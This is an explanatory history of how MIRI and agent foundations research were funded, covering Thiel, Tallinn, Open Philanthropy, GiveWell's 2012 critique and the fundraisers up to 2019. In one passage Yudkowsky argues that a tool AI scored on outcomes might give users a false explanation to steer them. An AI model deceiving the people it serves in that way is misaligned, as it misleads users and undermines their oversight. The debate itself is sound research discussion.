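# How MIRI and foundational AI alignment research were funded, 2000 to 2026

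## What was being paid for, and who paid

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a research charity in Berkeley, California, concerned with the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) more capable than people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded it in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and it took its present name in January 2013. For years it was the main home of *agent foundations*, the mathematical study of how an ideal agent should reason, make decisions and model itself. Private donors paid for that work, and the largest donors made their fortunes in software or cryptocurrency.

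The institute's aims have shifted more than once. Its first Form 990, the yearly public tax return of a US charity, gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. MIRI (2025) described its main focus from 2000 to about 2022 as technical research on building such systems without catastrophe. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that became its largest named donor, gave a different account of the early years in a 2016 review. It said the institute spent several years mostly writing for the public, influencing intellectuals and co-hosting a conference, and turned to full-time technical research only in 2013. MIRI (2024) dated the start of its retreat from alignment research to late 2020 and 2021, and its turn to public communication and policy to 2023. So MIRI has received donations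 for much longer than the period, from about 2013 to 2020, when they mainly funded technical research.

### Agent foundations

The field's founding document is *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), a research agenda by two MIRI researchers, Soares and Fallenstein. MIRI retitled the paper in July 2016, adding the label "agent foundations" to distinguish this work from a second agenda closer to machine learning, as it explained in an update to *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014).

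Soares and Fallenstein posed three problems: how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals it has, how to specify goals worth pursuing, and how to make sure the agent cooperates while its programmers correct their mistakes. Most of the agenda concerns the first, which they called "highly reliable agent design", because it offered the most questions that researchers could start on immediately. In one example from decision theory, an agent plays a single round of the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Standard causal reasoning recommends defecting, since neither player can affect the other's move. But two identical programs must make the same move, so either both cooperate or both defect, and cooperation is better for each. To get this right, an agent has to work out what would follow if a fixed program did something it does not actually do, and nobody had a satisfactory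 theory of that.

Soares and Fallenstein used the history of chess to argue that work on puzzles of this sort could make AI safer. In 1950 Claude Shannon described ideal play as a search through the tree of all possible moves. No computer could carry out the full search, but the idea of the tree lets a programmer explain why a practical shortcut works. Soares and Fallenstein hoped for a similar foundation for reasoning in general. They granted that in many fields working machines had come before the theory, but held that some of the theory ought to come first where a mistake could kill people.

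The best-known result of the programme is *logical induction*, MIRI's 2016 method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Take the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. Someone who has not done the calculation should put the chance at about 10%, since there are ten digits. Ordinary probability theory does not allow this answer. One of its laws is that if A implies B, then

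P(A) ≤ P(B).

If the digit is a 7, that follows from arithmetic alone. "1 + 1 = 2" therefore implies it, so a perfect reasoner must be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. The theory allows a reasoner to be uncertain about the world, but not about the result of a calculation.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed a solution that treats the reasoner's probabilities as prices in a stock market. Each statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 50% means a price of 50 cents. Suppose the market priced every claim of the form "the nth digit of pi is a 7" at 50 cents. A trader could sell one share for each digit, pay out on about one in ten, and make an average of 40 cents a share forever. The logical induction criterion rules out such markets. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical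 Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) gave a version in which no trading strategy with limited tolerance for risk may earn unbounded profits if a computer can run it in polynomial time (roughly, without the running time becoming unmanageable as the problem grows). If no quick method predicts the digits, the price has to settle near 10 cents.

Garrabrant and colleagues supplied an algorithm that meets the criterion and proved that many good properties follow from it. For instance, the probabilities become logically consistent in the limit, and they reflect patterns among mathematical facts well before those facts are proved. The researchers also acknowledged that the algorithm wastes computing power, does not choose which questions to work on, and has guarantees that hold only in the limit or after very long and poorly bounded times. They called it "theoretically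 interesting but ultimately impractical".

### Why ordinary money was scarce

A definition, an algorithm too slow to use and a set of proofs are a respectable return on a few researchers' salaries, but it is hard to say who would normally pay for them, since no company could sell a logical inductor. Coefficient Giving (2025), the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, argues that, in general, almost nobody has a strong profit motive to fund early research because its returns are uncertain and widely shared. It adds that AI companies collect the rewards of more capable systems while other people bear much of the risk. This argument for philanthropy comes from a philanthropic funder, and although it explains the absence of commercial money well enough, it gives donors no reason to prefer this research to other unprofitable research.

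Universities and science agencies fund unprofitable research mostly through established fields, and MIRI had sought problems outside them. Soares and Fallenstein wanted "uncrowded" topics that ordinary AI research might never solve. They left out program verification, which they considered crucial, largely because an active community already studied it. This approach avoided duplicating work but made peer reviewers harder to find. In its 2016 review, Open Philanthropy observed that MIRI's work did not always fall within any academic subfield, that few people clearly had the background to evaluate it, and that it would probably attract less money from traditional sources than most other research the grantmaker might support. Open Philanthropy had such trouble finding people with the right expertise that it sent one of the papers under assessment, on formal reasoning by a system about itself,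 to a single outside reviewer instead of two.

A donor in 2015 or 2025 also could not have settled the question by checking MIRI's predictions against data. *Agent foundations* (Altair, 2025), a researcher's account of the field, places it somewhere between mathematics and science, because it studies a real phenomenon, powerful agents, that does not exist yet, and the daily work is reading mathematics and trying to prove theorems. Altair compares this to Alan Turing's theory of computation, which came before the machines. One reader replied that computation may be unusually easy to formalise, that a theory that explains nothing about present AI models or human beings has earned no trust about future ones, and that without practical use no one in AI safety had a reason to fund it. Another reader cited relativity and information theory, which also began in thought. Both sides have real precedents.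 *My research agenda in agent foundations* describes the work as a search for a paradigm and says that even the basic objects of study remain unclear.

The field has stayed small. Shallow Review's *Theory*, part of a 2025 survey of technical AI safety, lists ten papers under agent foundations. To a funder, so low a number may mean that the work is neglected and an extra dollar would achieve more than usual, or that capable people have looked at it and preferred to do something else. Open Philanthropy gave weight to both possibilities in 2016. It doubted the research, but it also thought that if its doubts were mistaken, the shortage of other funders made its support more valuable.

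### The terms of charity finance

A recipient may spend a *general support* grant on any of its work. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) describes a typical one, of $3.75 million over three years. According to Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of Open Philanthropy's money, MIRI expected to spend it mostly on salaries for researchers, engineers and support staff. A *restricted gift* limits when the charity may spend the money or what it may spend it on. In 2021 an anonymous donor gave MIRI about $15.6 million with a cap on each year's spending, which MIRI's *May 2021 Newsletter* (2021) compared to a multi-year grant. Neither gift required MIRI to work on particular problems. A funder who gives on such terms influences the research mainly by deciding how much to give and whether to give again.

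In a *matching challenge*, a large donor promises to match what others give, up to a limit. For MIRI's December 2025 fundraiser, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a grant programme funded mostly by the Skype developer Jaan Tallinn, offered one dollar for each dollar from other donors, up to $1.6 million. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that other donors gave $1,802,437, so SFF owed the full amount and about $202,000 of the donations went unmatched. Small donors care whether a match is *counterfactual*, meaning that the large donor would not have paid the money to the same charity anyway, because otherwise their gifts bring in little extra money. MIRI told donors that it would receive the grant only if their gifts matched it, which is about as much assurance as an outsider normally gets.

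*Reserves* are money in hand, often stated as the months or years of spending they would cover. MIRI aims for at least two years. Late in 2025 it expected to spend about $8 million the following year, which implied a target of $16 million. It expected to have $10 million, so it set a fundraising goal of $6 million.

*Room for more funding* is the further money an organisation could put to good use, which depends on its plans as well as the money it already has. In 2016 MIRI had a budget of about $2 million a year. Nate Soares, then its executive director, told Open Philanthropy that with $3–4 million a year and two years of reserves he would stop spending extra time on fundraising. That budget would have paid for nine core researchers, four to eight supporting researchers, and staff for operations, fundraising and security. MIRI would have put anything beyond it into prizes for solving open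 problems. By its own estimate, MIRI had room for another $1–2 million a year, not counting the money needed to build up reserves. A funder may accept such an estimate and still doubt that the extra researchers would produce anything useful.

### The largest contributors

MIRI's list of donors still begins with Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. The organization began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017). It said it changed its name to mark its growing work advising other donors. In 2024 it directed over $100 million from people besides Tuna and Moskovitz.

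The table lists every named contributor above $1 million in MIRI's *Top Contributors*, which MIRI last updated on 30 April 2026. For comparison, it also includes the totals *Top Contributors* showed in November 2021. The last row comes from MIRI's announcement of the anonymous gift.

| Contributor | Who they are | Total, November 2021 | Total, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | Grantmaker, mainly for Moskovitz and Tuna | $14,758,050 | $15,925,143 |
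| Vitalik Buterin | Co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum | $5,411,216 | $5,411,216 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Grant programme, mostly Tallinn's money | not listed | $3,372,000 |
| Jaan Tallinn | Skype developer, giving directly | $1,085,447 | $1,631,447 |
| Thiel Foundation | Foundation of the PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel | $1,627,000 | $1,627,000 |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | Charity that made grants to MIRI in 2019 and 2020 | $1,101,000 | $1,101,000 |
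| Anonymous cryptocurrency investor | One gift, 2021 | not listed | not listed; gave $15,592,829 |

MIRI has had 4,813 contributors, but it names only those who have given at least $5,000 and want recognition. The largest may well be the anonymous investor. MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) credits the same person with an earlier gift of $1.01 million in 2017, for a total of about $16.6 million. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* also ranks an anonymous investor above Open Philanthropy, but dates that donor's gifts to 2018 and 2021 and attributes a 2017 gift to someone else. The discrepancy matters a little because Open Philanthropy's total has since overtaken the 2021 gift alone.

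Two gifts that MIRI announced in spring 2026 are also missing: $10 million from Moskovitz and $2.9 million from another anonymous donor, both given early that year. Open Philanthropy's total has risen by less than $1.2 million since 2021, so it cannot include Moskovitz's $10 million. With that gift added, the fortune he shares with Tuna has supplied nearly $26 million and is clearly MIRI's largest source of money. Tallinn's total also rises, to about $5 million, if SFF's grants are counted with his own.

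Adding the totals together may count some money twice, because MIRI includes "matching funds leveraged" in them. A donor whose $50,000 drew a $50,000 match might appear at $100,000, and the matching donor's total might include the same $50,000 match.

A lifetime total also doesn't show what the money paid for. According to Timelines, Thiel's support began in the winter of 2005–06, some seven years before MIRI turned to mathematics. SFF had no entry in November 2021, so as far as the two lists show, all of its $3.4 million came after MIRI had begun to cut its research. Roughly three-fifths of all the money in the table came late in the research years, within about a year of MIRI's decision to scale the research down. This included Open Philanthropy's largest grant, about $7.7 million in 2020, as well as $4.4 million of Buterin's total and the anonymous $15.6 million, both of which MIRI received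 in the spring of 2021.

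## Early patrons and GiveWell's refusal, 2000 to 2013

Brian and Sabine Atkins, two of the institute's three founders, were also its first patrons. Timelines gives no figure for what they spent, but its dates suggest that they paid the costs more or less alone at first. The institute opened on 27 July 2000, when Yudkowsky was 20, and did not accept donations until 8 April 2001, after receiving tax-exempt status.

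In those years the institute spent its money trying to build an AI. Its agent foundations agenda came later, in 2014. In July 2001 it launched Flare, a programming language meant to help create a superhuman AI, and cancelled it in 2003. In April 2003 Yudkowsky told a mailing list that the institute needed an executive director and "extremely bright programmers", and that he hoped to attract the programmers by writing a book on rationality.

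### Thiel's money

Under Tyler Emerson, who became executive director in March 2004, the institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area and found a much richer donor in Peter Thiel. He matched donations up to $100,000 between 20 December 2005 and 19 February 2006, and other donors gave enough to receive the full match. Thiel joined the institute's board of advisors before the campaign closed. In May 2006 the institute held the first Singularity Summit at Stanford, and the Summit became a yearly public conference on AI and other future technology.

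Thiel soon became one of the institute's main funders. In February 2011, staff told GiveWell (2011) that the institute had taken in $500,000–700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from Thiel. His share was between a third and a half of its income. *SIAI—An Examination*, a 2011 study of the institute's tax returns, likewise found that Thiel and several other big donors supplied most of the revenue, though it described the donor base as improving. Timelines dates the end of Thiel's role as an important funder to 2015.

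Thiel's reasons for giving are less clear. Holden Karnofsky, who had started GiveWell with Elie Hassenfeld in 2007, watched Thiel speak at the Summits and concluded that Thiel disagreed with the institute. Thiel seemed to believe that faster innovation in general was good, which is hard to reconcile with the view that advanced AI will be catastrophic by default. Karnofsky could find no statement on record of Thiel endorsing the institute's specific arguments, and guessed that Thiel might be giving to support the Summit or to encourage interest in ambitious technology.

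That was a critic's guess about Thiel's motives. By 2011, though, the Summit made a small profit, so Thiel's money was in effect paying for other things. The institute spent about $500,000 a year on some mathematics about safe AI and a good deal of other work. Four salaries came to about $226,000, of which Yudkowsky's was the largest at $80,000, and a visiting fellows programme cost another $15,000 a month. Staff also described plans for a "Persistent Problems Group", a panel of well-known experts who would make sense of the academic literature on subjects such as nutrition. A few years earlier, the institute had made a grant to OpenCog, a general AI software project led by Ben Goertzel, then the institute's director of research, but it had since lost interest in the project.

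### The theft of 2009

In November 2009 an intern, Amy Willey Labenz, discovered that someone had been embezzling from the institute. The institute reported losing $118,803 to the theft that year, about 22% of its budget, which Karnofsky gives as $541,080. In its statement, the institute blamed a contractor, but Timelines attributes the theft to two former employees. One board member later wrote that the board had expected donors to punish the institute for reporting the theft but reported it anyway, partly because it felt it owed donors honesty.

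Willey Labenz became chief compliance officer that December and chief operating officer the following April. According to a reply in the discussion of *SIAI—An Examination*, board members could now watch the bank accounts online and began reviewing transactions at their monthly meetings. The board had also changed, and now consisted of Yudkowsky, the institute's president Michael Vassar and three major recent donors. Donors therefore held a majority of the seats and could influence strategy without threatening to stop giving.

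### What Tallinn told Karnofsky

Jaan Tallinn and another donor, Edwin Evans, made the next large matching offer, which covered every dollar given between 21 December 2010 and 20 January 2011, up to $125,000, or about a quarter of annual spending. Tallinn's reasons are much better documented than Thiel's, because he explained them to Karnofsky by phone and email over several weeks in May and June 2011. Dario Amodei, now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, joined the phone call on Karnofsky's side of the argument.

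In Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), the edited record of their exchange, Karnofsky opened by asking whether the institute had produced papers or tools likely to help make AI safe. Tallinn replied that he had limited knowledge of its research output. He thought its most important contribution "by far" was pointing out the problem, since the AI developers he spoke to often hadn't considered it. He also valued the Summit as a place to spread the ideas. Next he wanted tools, such as "tripwires" that would shut down an AI if its behaviour strayed from what its makers expected. He thought the institute had enough funding for what it was then doing, and that the obvious use for more would be to widen the search for answers.

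So Tallinn was not giving money as a reward for results. He put the chance of humanity dying in an AI disaster in double digits, and compared the situation to a terminal disease, where a patient looks for any cure without asking whether the research has commercial by-products. As a programmer, he vouched that the staff were intelligent and immersed in the problem. He knew of two to five groups in the world that took safety seriously, and he wanted many more.

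Karnofsky doubted the timing. He said that working on such tools now seemed "a bit like trying to design Facebook before the Internet was in use". He expected that well before anyone built a general AI, people would have specialised AI systems that could redo the institute's work faster and better. Amodei's objection was broader. Tallinn had talked of defusing a bomb, but Amodei thought that there might be no bomb, that it might look quite different, or that the steps people associated with defusing it might set it off.

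Most of the emails concern a hypothetical system that Karnofsky modelled on Google Maps. It would predict the results of each possible action, rank the actions, and report the best one to a person, but take no action itself. Tallinn answered that such a system would be unstable because anyone could turn it into an agent by writing a short "master" program that repeatedly asked it for the best next action and carried out each answer. He also said that Karnofsky's scenario would make the institute's work irrelevant only if the first general AI was of this kind, had no side effects while computing its answers, and could not be used to build another kind of AI. Tallinn gave that combination less than a 10% chance, and probably less than 1%. Karnofsky said the summary wasn't exactly his position but was close enough for the time being. By the end of the exchange, they had traced most of their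 disagreement about the institute to different expectations of how people would design and use future AI software.

### Karnofsky's objections to the argument

Karnofsky had known of the institute since 2007. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years* (2016), he recalled finding the subject fascinating but feeling unqualified to judge it. He gave most weight to the fact that few people with relevant expertise endorsed the institute, and inferred that the experts had good counterarguments, even if he didn't know what they were. In public he was mildly negative. In GiveWell (2010), he said that AI posed enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject, but that the institute was not a strong opportunity for a donor.

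Until September 2011, GiveWell could also say that the institute fell outside its scope. That month it announced GiveWell Labs, a project open to any kind of giving. On 11 May 2012 Karnofsky published his reasons for still not recommending the institute on Less Wrong, the discussion site that Yudkowsky had started in 2009, where he expected everyone interested to see them. GiveWell stood behind the decision, but the arguments were Karnofsky's alone. He thanked Amodei and Cari Tuna, among others, for comments on a draft. Tuna's foundation would later supply most of the money behind MIRI's largest grants.

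As Karnofsky understood it, the institute expected someone to build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine far more intelligent than people in every relevant way. The machine would pursue some goal, and nobody would be able to stop it. Almost any goal would be disastrous unless the machine's makers had taken great care to make it "Friendly", meaning compatible with what people want. The institute therefore believed the world needed a theory of Friendliness before anyone built an AGI. Karnofsky made three objections to this argument.

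Karnofsky began by assuming that the institute built an AGI, had a formal argument that the AGI was Friendly, and got 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people to check the argument. Even then, he put the chance of catastrophe above 90%. He cited Wei Dai, a Less Wrong reader who had compared the problem to cryptography. Cryptographers have had decades of practice at proving systems secure, but they still find that a proof is wrong or that it relied on a bad definition of "secure". A proof of Friendliness could fail in the same ways, and also because the AGI's model of the world was flawed. Karnofsky thought that complicated plans like this one, which nobody can test and adjust, usually fail.

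Karnofsky's second objection was the one he had earlier raised with Tallinn. A program that plans works out which action would best achieve a given aim, based on the available data. An "agent" then carries out that action, while a "tool" only displays it with an explanation. Karnofsky believed that practically all existing software let programmers separate the calculation from the action and leave the action out. He argued that a general AI that ran as a tool would be much safer, and could help people work out how to build a safe agent. He was bothered that the institute had published almost nothing on this approach.

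Some of the people Karnofsky had argued with replied that competitors racing for power would build agents anyway. He answered that a programmer reckless enough to do so wouldn't slow down to apply a theory of Friendliness either, and that this risk therefore called for security measures. This seems too quick, because it treats every builder of agents as reckless. A careful team might build an agent because it was more useful, and would want the theory.

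Karnofsky's third objection was that the scenario depended on too many specific assumptions. Specialised AI might change the world so much that any earlier theory became useless, or programmers might find that making a system intelligent and making it helpful were the same task. He thought it more than 90% likely that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be nonsensical, irrelevant or unimportant.

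These objections led him to conclude that the institute's work would most likely have no effect, and that if it did have one, it would increase the risk of human extinction by encouraging people to build agents.

### His objections to the organisation, and to giving

Karnofsky didn't think the institute had the kind of track record that might have made up for weak arguments. He wrote that it had few impressive endorsements and avoided tests of its ability, such as producing a commercially useful invention along the way. Its staff and supporters seemed to believe, without evidence he found compelling, that they were more rational than other people, and he thought this made them dismiss critics and hire people who already agreed with them. He found Yudkowsky's long series of essays on rationality, the *Sequences*, enjoyable and mostly right, but he didn't think it demonstrated ability any more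 than an essay on what makes a good basketball player shows that the writer can play.

Two of his complaints were directly about the use of money. He considered the theft a major failure of hiring or internal controls, and had seen no satisfactory public account of it. He also saw little connection between the institute's goals and its activities. The institute existed to develop Friendly AI or a theory of it, but it seemed to spend most of its time on Less Wrong posts, rationality training and, in Yudkowsky's case, popular books.

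Many supporters had told him that none of this mattered much, because with stakes so high even a tiny chance of success made the institute a good investment. The reasoning multiplies probability by value. Suppose a charity might save 10 quadrillion future lives and has a one-in-a-trillion chance of doing so:

10¹⁶ × 10⁻¹² = 10,000 lives in expectation,

which is far more than most donors could hope to save in any other way. The trouble is that the same sum works for any project whose backers name a large enough prize, and nobody can tell a one-in-a-trillion chance from a chance a million times smaller. Karnofsky rejected the argument as a form of "Pascal's Mugging", a term that came from the institute itself, and he noted that Yudkowsky and Vassar rejected it too. They believed that people should support the institute only if its arguments and its staff were strong. In an email conversation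 that MIRI (2014) published later, Karnofsky looked back on these exchanges through a mock dialogue in which Less Wrong readers meet his doubts with "But if there's even a chance!"

He thought reducing the risk of human extinction was a fairly promising area for philanthropy. He advised donors who cared about it to put their money in a donor-advised fund, an account from which they could make grants later, and to say publicly what it was for. For anyone who accepted his criticisms, he argued, withholding money in this way would probably serve the institute's mission better than giving to it, "through incentive effects alone". The publicly announced money would give the institute a reason to improve and other people a reason to start something better. He still thought the case for the institute having some funding was stronger than the case for it having as much as it did.

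### The replies

Luke Muehlhauser, who had been executive director for six months, saw a draft and at once wrote that most of Karnofsky's complaints were either correct, especially those about past competence, or incorrect but never clearly answered in print. Karnofsky had offered to read up to 50,000 words of authorised response and received just under 14,000.

Yudkowsky disputed the tool argument. His main point was that building a safe tool would require nearly the same experts as building a safe agent. He argued that both need a model of the world, a way to search for plans and some account of what the user wants, and that someone has to see how the mathematics of each part could go wrong. He compared denying this overlap to thinking that a statistician who can predict orange sales couldn't predict banana sales.

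Yudkowsky also argued that "just show me the plan" hides most of the difficulty. If the tool recommends a DNA sequence and claims that the resulting protein cures cancer, its users can't check the claim. If programmers score the tool on how good the final outcome is, it may score best by giving a false explanation that leads the user to that outcome. He thought Karnofsky saw software as normally running as a tool because he had noticed only the programs that talk to people. Cars apply stability control without asking the driver, and trading programs place orders in microseconds. Yudkowsky added that none of the well-known AI researchers he listed, including John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, had thought of tools as the obvious answer, so he didn't consider the institute negligent for not discussing them.

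The examples of the car and the trading program seriously weakened Karnofsky's argument, because he had relied on the history of software to argue that tools were the default. The claim about shared expertise, if true, would also overturn his conclusion that the institute's research made matters worse. But donors had to take that claim largely on trust, from an organisation that had not yet assembled the research team it described.

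Muehlhauser answered the remaining objections. He said the institute had always described Friendly AI as extremely hard, so a 90% chance of failure was no reason not to try to lower it. Its researchers would not rely on a single theory, he argued, since part of their job would be to judge which work was likely to stay relevant. He said the institute lacked endorsements partly because it hadn't tried very hard to get them. As for the donor-advised fund, he pointed out that the charity running it would have no legal duty to follow the donor's wishes, and that withholding money from the institute would stop improvements already under way.

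He wrote that the institute had done so little research because it lacked the money and people for a proper research team. Such a team would need at least a few million dollars a year, and enough people who cared about the problem that some of them would be exceptional mathematicians. The institute had therefore spent its time building a movement that might supply both.

Karnofsky was not persuaded. He accepted that several of his criticisms lost force if the institute's mission was broader than he had assumed, but said that a broad mission required stronger evidence that the organisation was exceptional. The main achievements Muehlhauser offered were the *Sequences*, the Summit and Yudkowsky's fan fiction *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. Karnofsky had enjoyed all three but didn't think they were sufficient evidence. He added that an organisation with a narrow mission had an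 easier task, because if it worked only on, say, how to design provably safe goals for an AI, it could promise specific results that outsiders could check.

### What changed, and who changed it

Within a year the institute looked much more like that narrow organisation. It held its first workshop on logic, probability and reflection in November 2012. On 6 December Singularity University, a separate organisation, announced that it had acquired the Summit. On 13 April 2013 Muehlhauser announced that the institute would put less effort into public outreach and shift its research to the mathematics of Friendly AI. In October 2013 Karnofsky asked who was working on what. According to Open Philanthropy (2013), Yudkowsky would next write up open problems in Friendly AI, and the researcher Paul Christiano was developing a theory of probability for mathematics that had come out of the November workshop.

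The institute shed much of what Karnofsky had called a distraction, but the credit is not all his, because several of the changes had begun before he published. The institute tightened control of its bank accounts after the theft. It made Muehlhauser executive director in November 2011, and Karnofsky's post praised the new leadership. The rationality training was already moving to a separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, whose name the institute had announced three days before the post appeared.

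Muehlhauser's account of the reforms makes outside pressure look even less important. He wrote that the earlier institute had "tested every method except the method of trying". He had no management experience, and said he had solved almost every problem by reading what experts recommended, asking people who had solved it before, and doing what they said. When he phoned the institute's advisors, most said that nobody there had ever asked them for advice.

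Karnofsky's post may have had more effect on the work still to be done. In the discussion that followed, one reader said that a friend studying accounting would never give to a charity without audited accounts. Muehlhauser replied that he was already hiring a bookkeeper to get the books ready for an audit, and promised to honour any donation earmarked for that purpose. The sale of the Summit and the shift to research both came after the post and fit its advice. They also fit what Muehlhauser had said he would do once he could, and what Tallinn had wanted in 2011, when he said that tools were clearly more valuable than awareness.

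GiveWell had never recommended the institute, so its refusal can't have brought about the reforms by taking money away. Donors made the reforms possible indirectly. Yudkowsky said the improvements could not have happened without more funding than in earlier years. Muehlhauser doubted this and listed changes that had cost very little. Yudkowsky then made his point more convincingly. He had known that he couldn't run the organisation himself, and the other people he had hoped would manage it hadn't succeeded, but steady donations had kept the institute going long enough to take a risk on Muehlhauser. On this account, money from Thiel, Tallinn and the others gave the staff time to make reforms of their own choosing.

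MIRI also turned to research before it had the few million dollars a year that Muehlhauser had said a team would need. Three years later, its budget was still only about $2 million. The shortage of money may have delayed the research, but MIRI could have moved towards it earlier if its leaders had made it their priority. Karnofsky's criticism probably sharpened a change of direction that the new management already favoured.

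### Karnofsky's change of mind

By 2016 Karnofsky was an advocate of the cause. He explained why in the long account already mentioned and in a summary, *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016). The most important change was in how he interpreted experts' silence. In 2012 he had assumed that any topic this important would have a community of qualified people, and that if they ignored the institute they must have strong reasons. After he moved to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked in AI and began to suspect that their colleagues weren't interested or feared looking unserious.

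The decisive test of Karnofsky's view was the reception of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Karnofsky had skimmed it before publication and thought its message much the same as MIRI's, but more carefully put, so he expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead it drew much favourable attention, and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that giving machines the right goals was a real problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms weak, and saw no AI researcher using his distinction between tools and agents. Reports from a safety conference in Puerto Rico finally convinced him that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody he knew of had clearly thought harder about the risks than Bostrom or the relevant staff at MIRI.

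Developments in AI had also weakened his argument. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn rewards, seemed to make agents easier to build than tools, and deep learning made it very hard to see how a program reached its answers. He had recognised both possibilities in 2012 but thought them unlikely. He still saw some potential in tools, though less than before.

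In Open Philanthropy's longer document, Karnofsky acknowledged that his changing social circle was a real though minor influence on his views. By then he shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who was well connected among people worried about AI. Karnofsky thought that new evidence had changed his mind, that he had not been unreasonable earlier, and that a reader who still held his old opinions might not be unreasonable either.

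Karnofsky wrote that MIRI had improved its operations and addressed some of his criticisms, particularly about its lack of focus, but he listed this among the lesser reasons for changing his mind. He had mainly reversed his judgment of the problem, and to a smaller extent his judgment of the people working on it. But when Open Philanthropy made its first grant to MIRI in 2016, it still had serious doubts about whether MIRI's mathematics would help solve the problem.

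## Annual fundraisers, 2013 to 2019

In its first year as a mathematical research group, MIRI relied on donations. It raised about $1.66 million in the year to March 2014, none of it from grants, according to its *2013 in Review* (2014). Three men gave more than half: the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb gave $525,000, Thiel $250,000 and Tallinn $100,000. Other individuals and their employers gave $690,000. MIRI appealed to such donors through public fundraisers, usually held each summer and winter, and from 2016 once a year.

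| Drive | Goal | Raised | Donors | Average gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2015 | $250,000, then $500,000 | $631,957 | 263 | $2,403 |
| Autumn 2016 | $750,000 | $589,248 | 251 | $2,348 |
| Winter 2018 | $500,000, then $1.2 million | $951,817 | 348 | $2,735 |
| December 2019 | $1 million | $601,120 | about 259 | $2,321 |

Most donors probably gave much less than these averages. MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (2020) says that one to four large donors strongly affect the total each year. The 2018 total also includes a lot of matching money. Without it, that year's average falls to about $1,720.

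### Thiel's three-to-one match

According to MIRI (2013), Thiel offered to match most gifts to the winter 2013 drive dollar for dollar, but to add three dollars for every one if a donor who had previously given less than $5,000 in total gave or pledged at least $5,000. A first gift of $5,000 therefore brought MIRI $20,000.

The drive was due to end on 15 January 2014, but donors completed it three weeks early. MIRI's *Winter 2013 Fundraiser Completed!* (2013) credited the three-to-one matching rate, which had attracted ten new large donors, an unusually high number. Thiel owed at least $150,000 on their gifts alone. MIRI then told anyone who was still deciding whether to donate to give to the Center for Applied Rationality instead.

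So the offer seems to have persuaded new donors to give. It is less clear that it led Thiel to give more, since he had also given $250,000 in the year to February 2011 and might have done so again without a match.

MIRI also asked nearly everyone who had given more than $3,000 in 2013 how they had found it. Of about 35 respondents, 21 had come through Yudkowsky's blog posts and four through his Harry Potter fan fiction. Karnofsky had criticised the institute for spending time on such writing, but it had brought in most of these donors, who now funded the research. About half of the respondents said they were excited by the new technical focus. MIRI found it very hard to win donors who didn't already know these ideas well, and decided to concentrate on people who did.

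This limited how fast donations could grow. MIRI set a "stretch" goal of $1.7 million for 2014 and apparently missed it. It later reported that contributions rose 28% in 2015 to $1,584,109, which implies about $1.24 million for 2014.

### The growth plans of 2015

Nate Soares became executive director in June 2015 and dropped the match from that summer's drive. Soares (2015) explained that the large donors who would normally have put up matching funds were donating outright instead. Dropping the match was more candid, since it showed that at least some of these donors would give without conditions.

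In place of a match, MIRI (2015) published five funding targets and said what it would do at each:

- At $250,000 it would keep a year's spending in reserve and hire one to three researchers, on top of the three it had and the two about to start.
- At $500,000 it would grow to about ten core researchers and could hire one or two specialists in type theory, a field between mathematics and computer science.
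- At $1.5 million it would pay someone to recruit top mathematicians from around the world, and make better job offers.
- At $3 million it would build up its reserves and take on side projects such as specialised conferences and programming tournaments.
- At $6 million it would start new research teams to attack the alignment problem from very different angles.

Donors decided how fast MIRI grew but had little say over what it studied, because only reaching the $6 million target would have funded a real alternative to its existing agenda.

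The drive raised $631,957 from 263 donors, beating MIRI's previous record by more than $200,000 and passing the first two targets. MIRI (2015) credited mid-sized donors in particular, because many more people than before gave between $5,000 and $50,000.

MIRI only partly carried out the $500,000 plan. Its research team grew from three to six during 2015, but one of the four new researchers had joined in March, and MIRI's *Targets 1 and 2* (2015) shows that it could already fund two more when the drive began. In autumn 2016 it had six research fellows and one assistant, short of ten. It had not hired a type theorist, and an intern was doing that work. A planned programme for visiting professors had become a three-week series of talks and discussions with more than fifty researchers.

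MIRI used money from the drive to start paying its previously unpaid "research associates", which may have mattered more than the head count. Scott Garrabrant was a research associate before joining full-time in December 2015, and the next year he was lead author of *Logical Induction*, the institute's best-known result. He had come to MIRI's attention at a summer workshop and might have done the work anyway, but small donors can reasonably claim to have helped pay for it.

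The winter drive that followed raised $328,148, which met its first target of $150,000 ("holding steady") but not its second of $450,000. MIRI planned to spend $1,825,000 over the next year: $850,000 on research salaries, $475,000 on administrative salaries, $250,000 on workshops and other research events, and $250,000 on rent and other business costs.

### Grants from the Future of Life Institute

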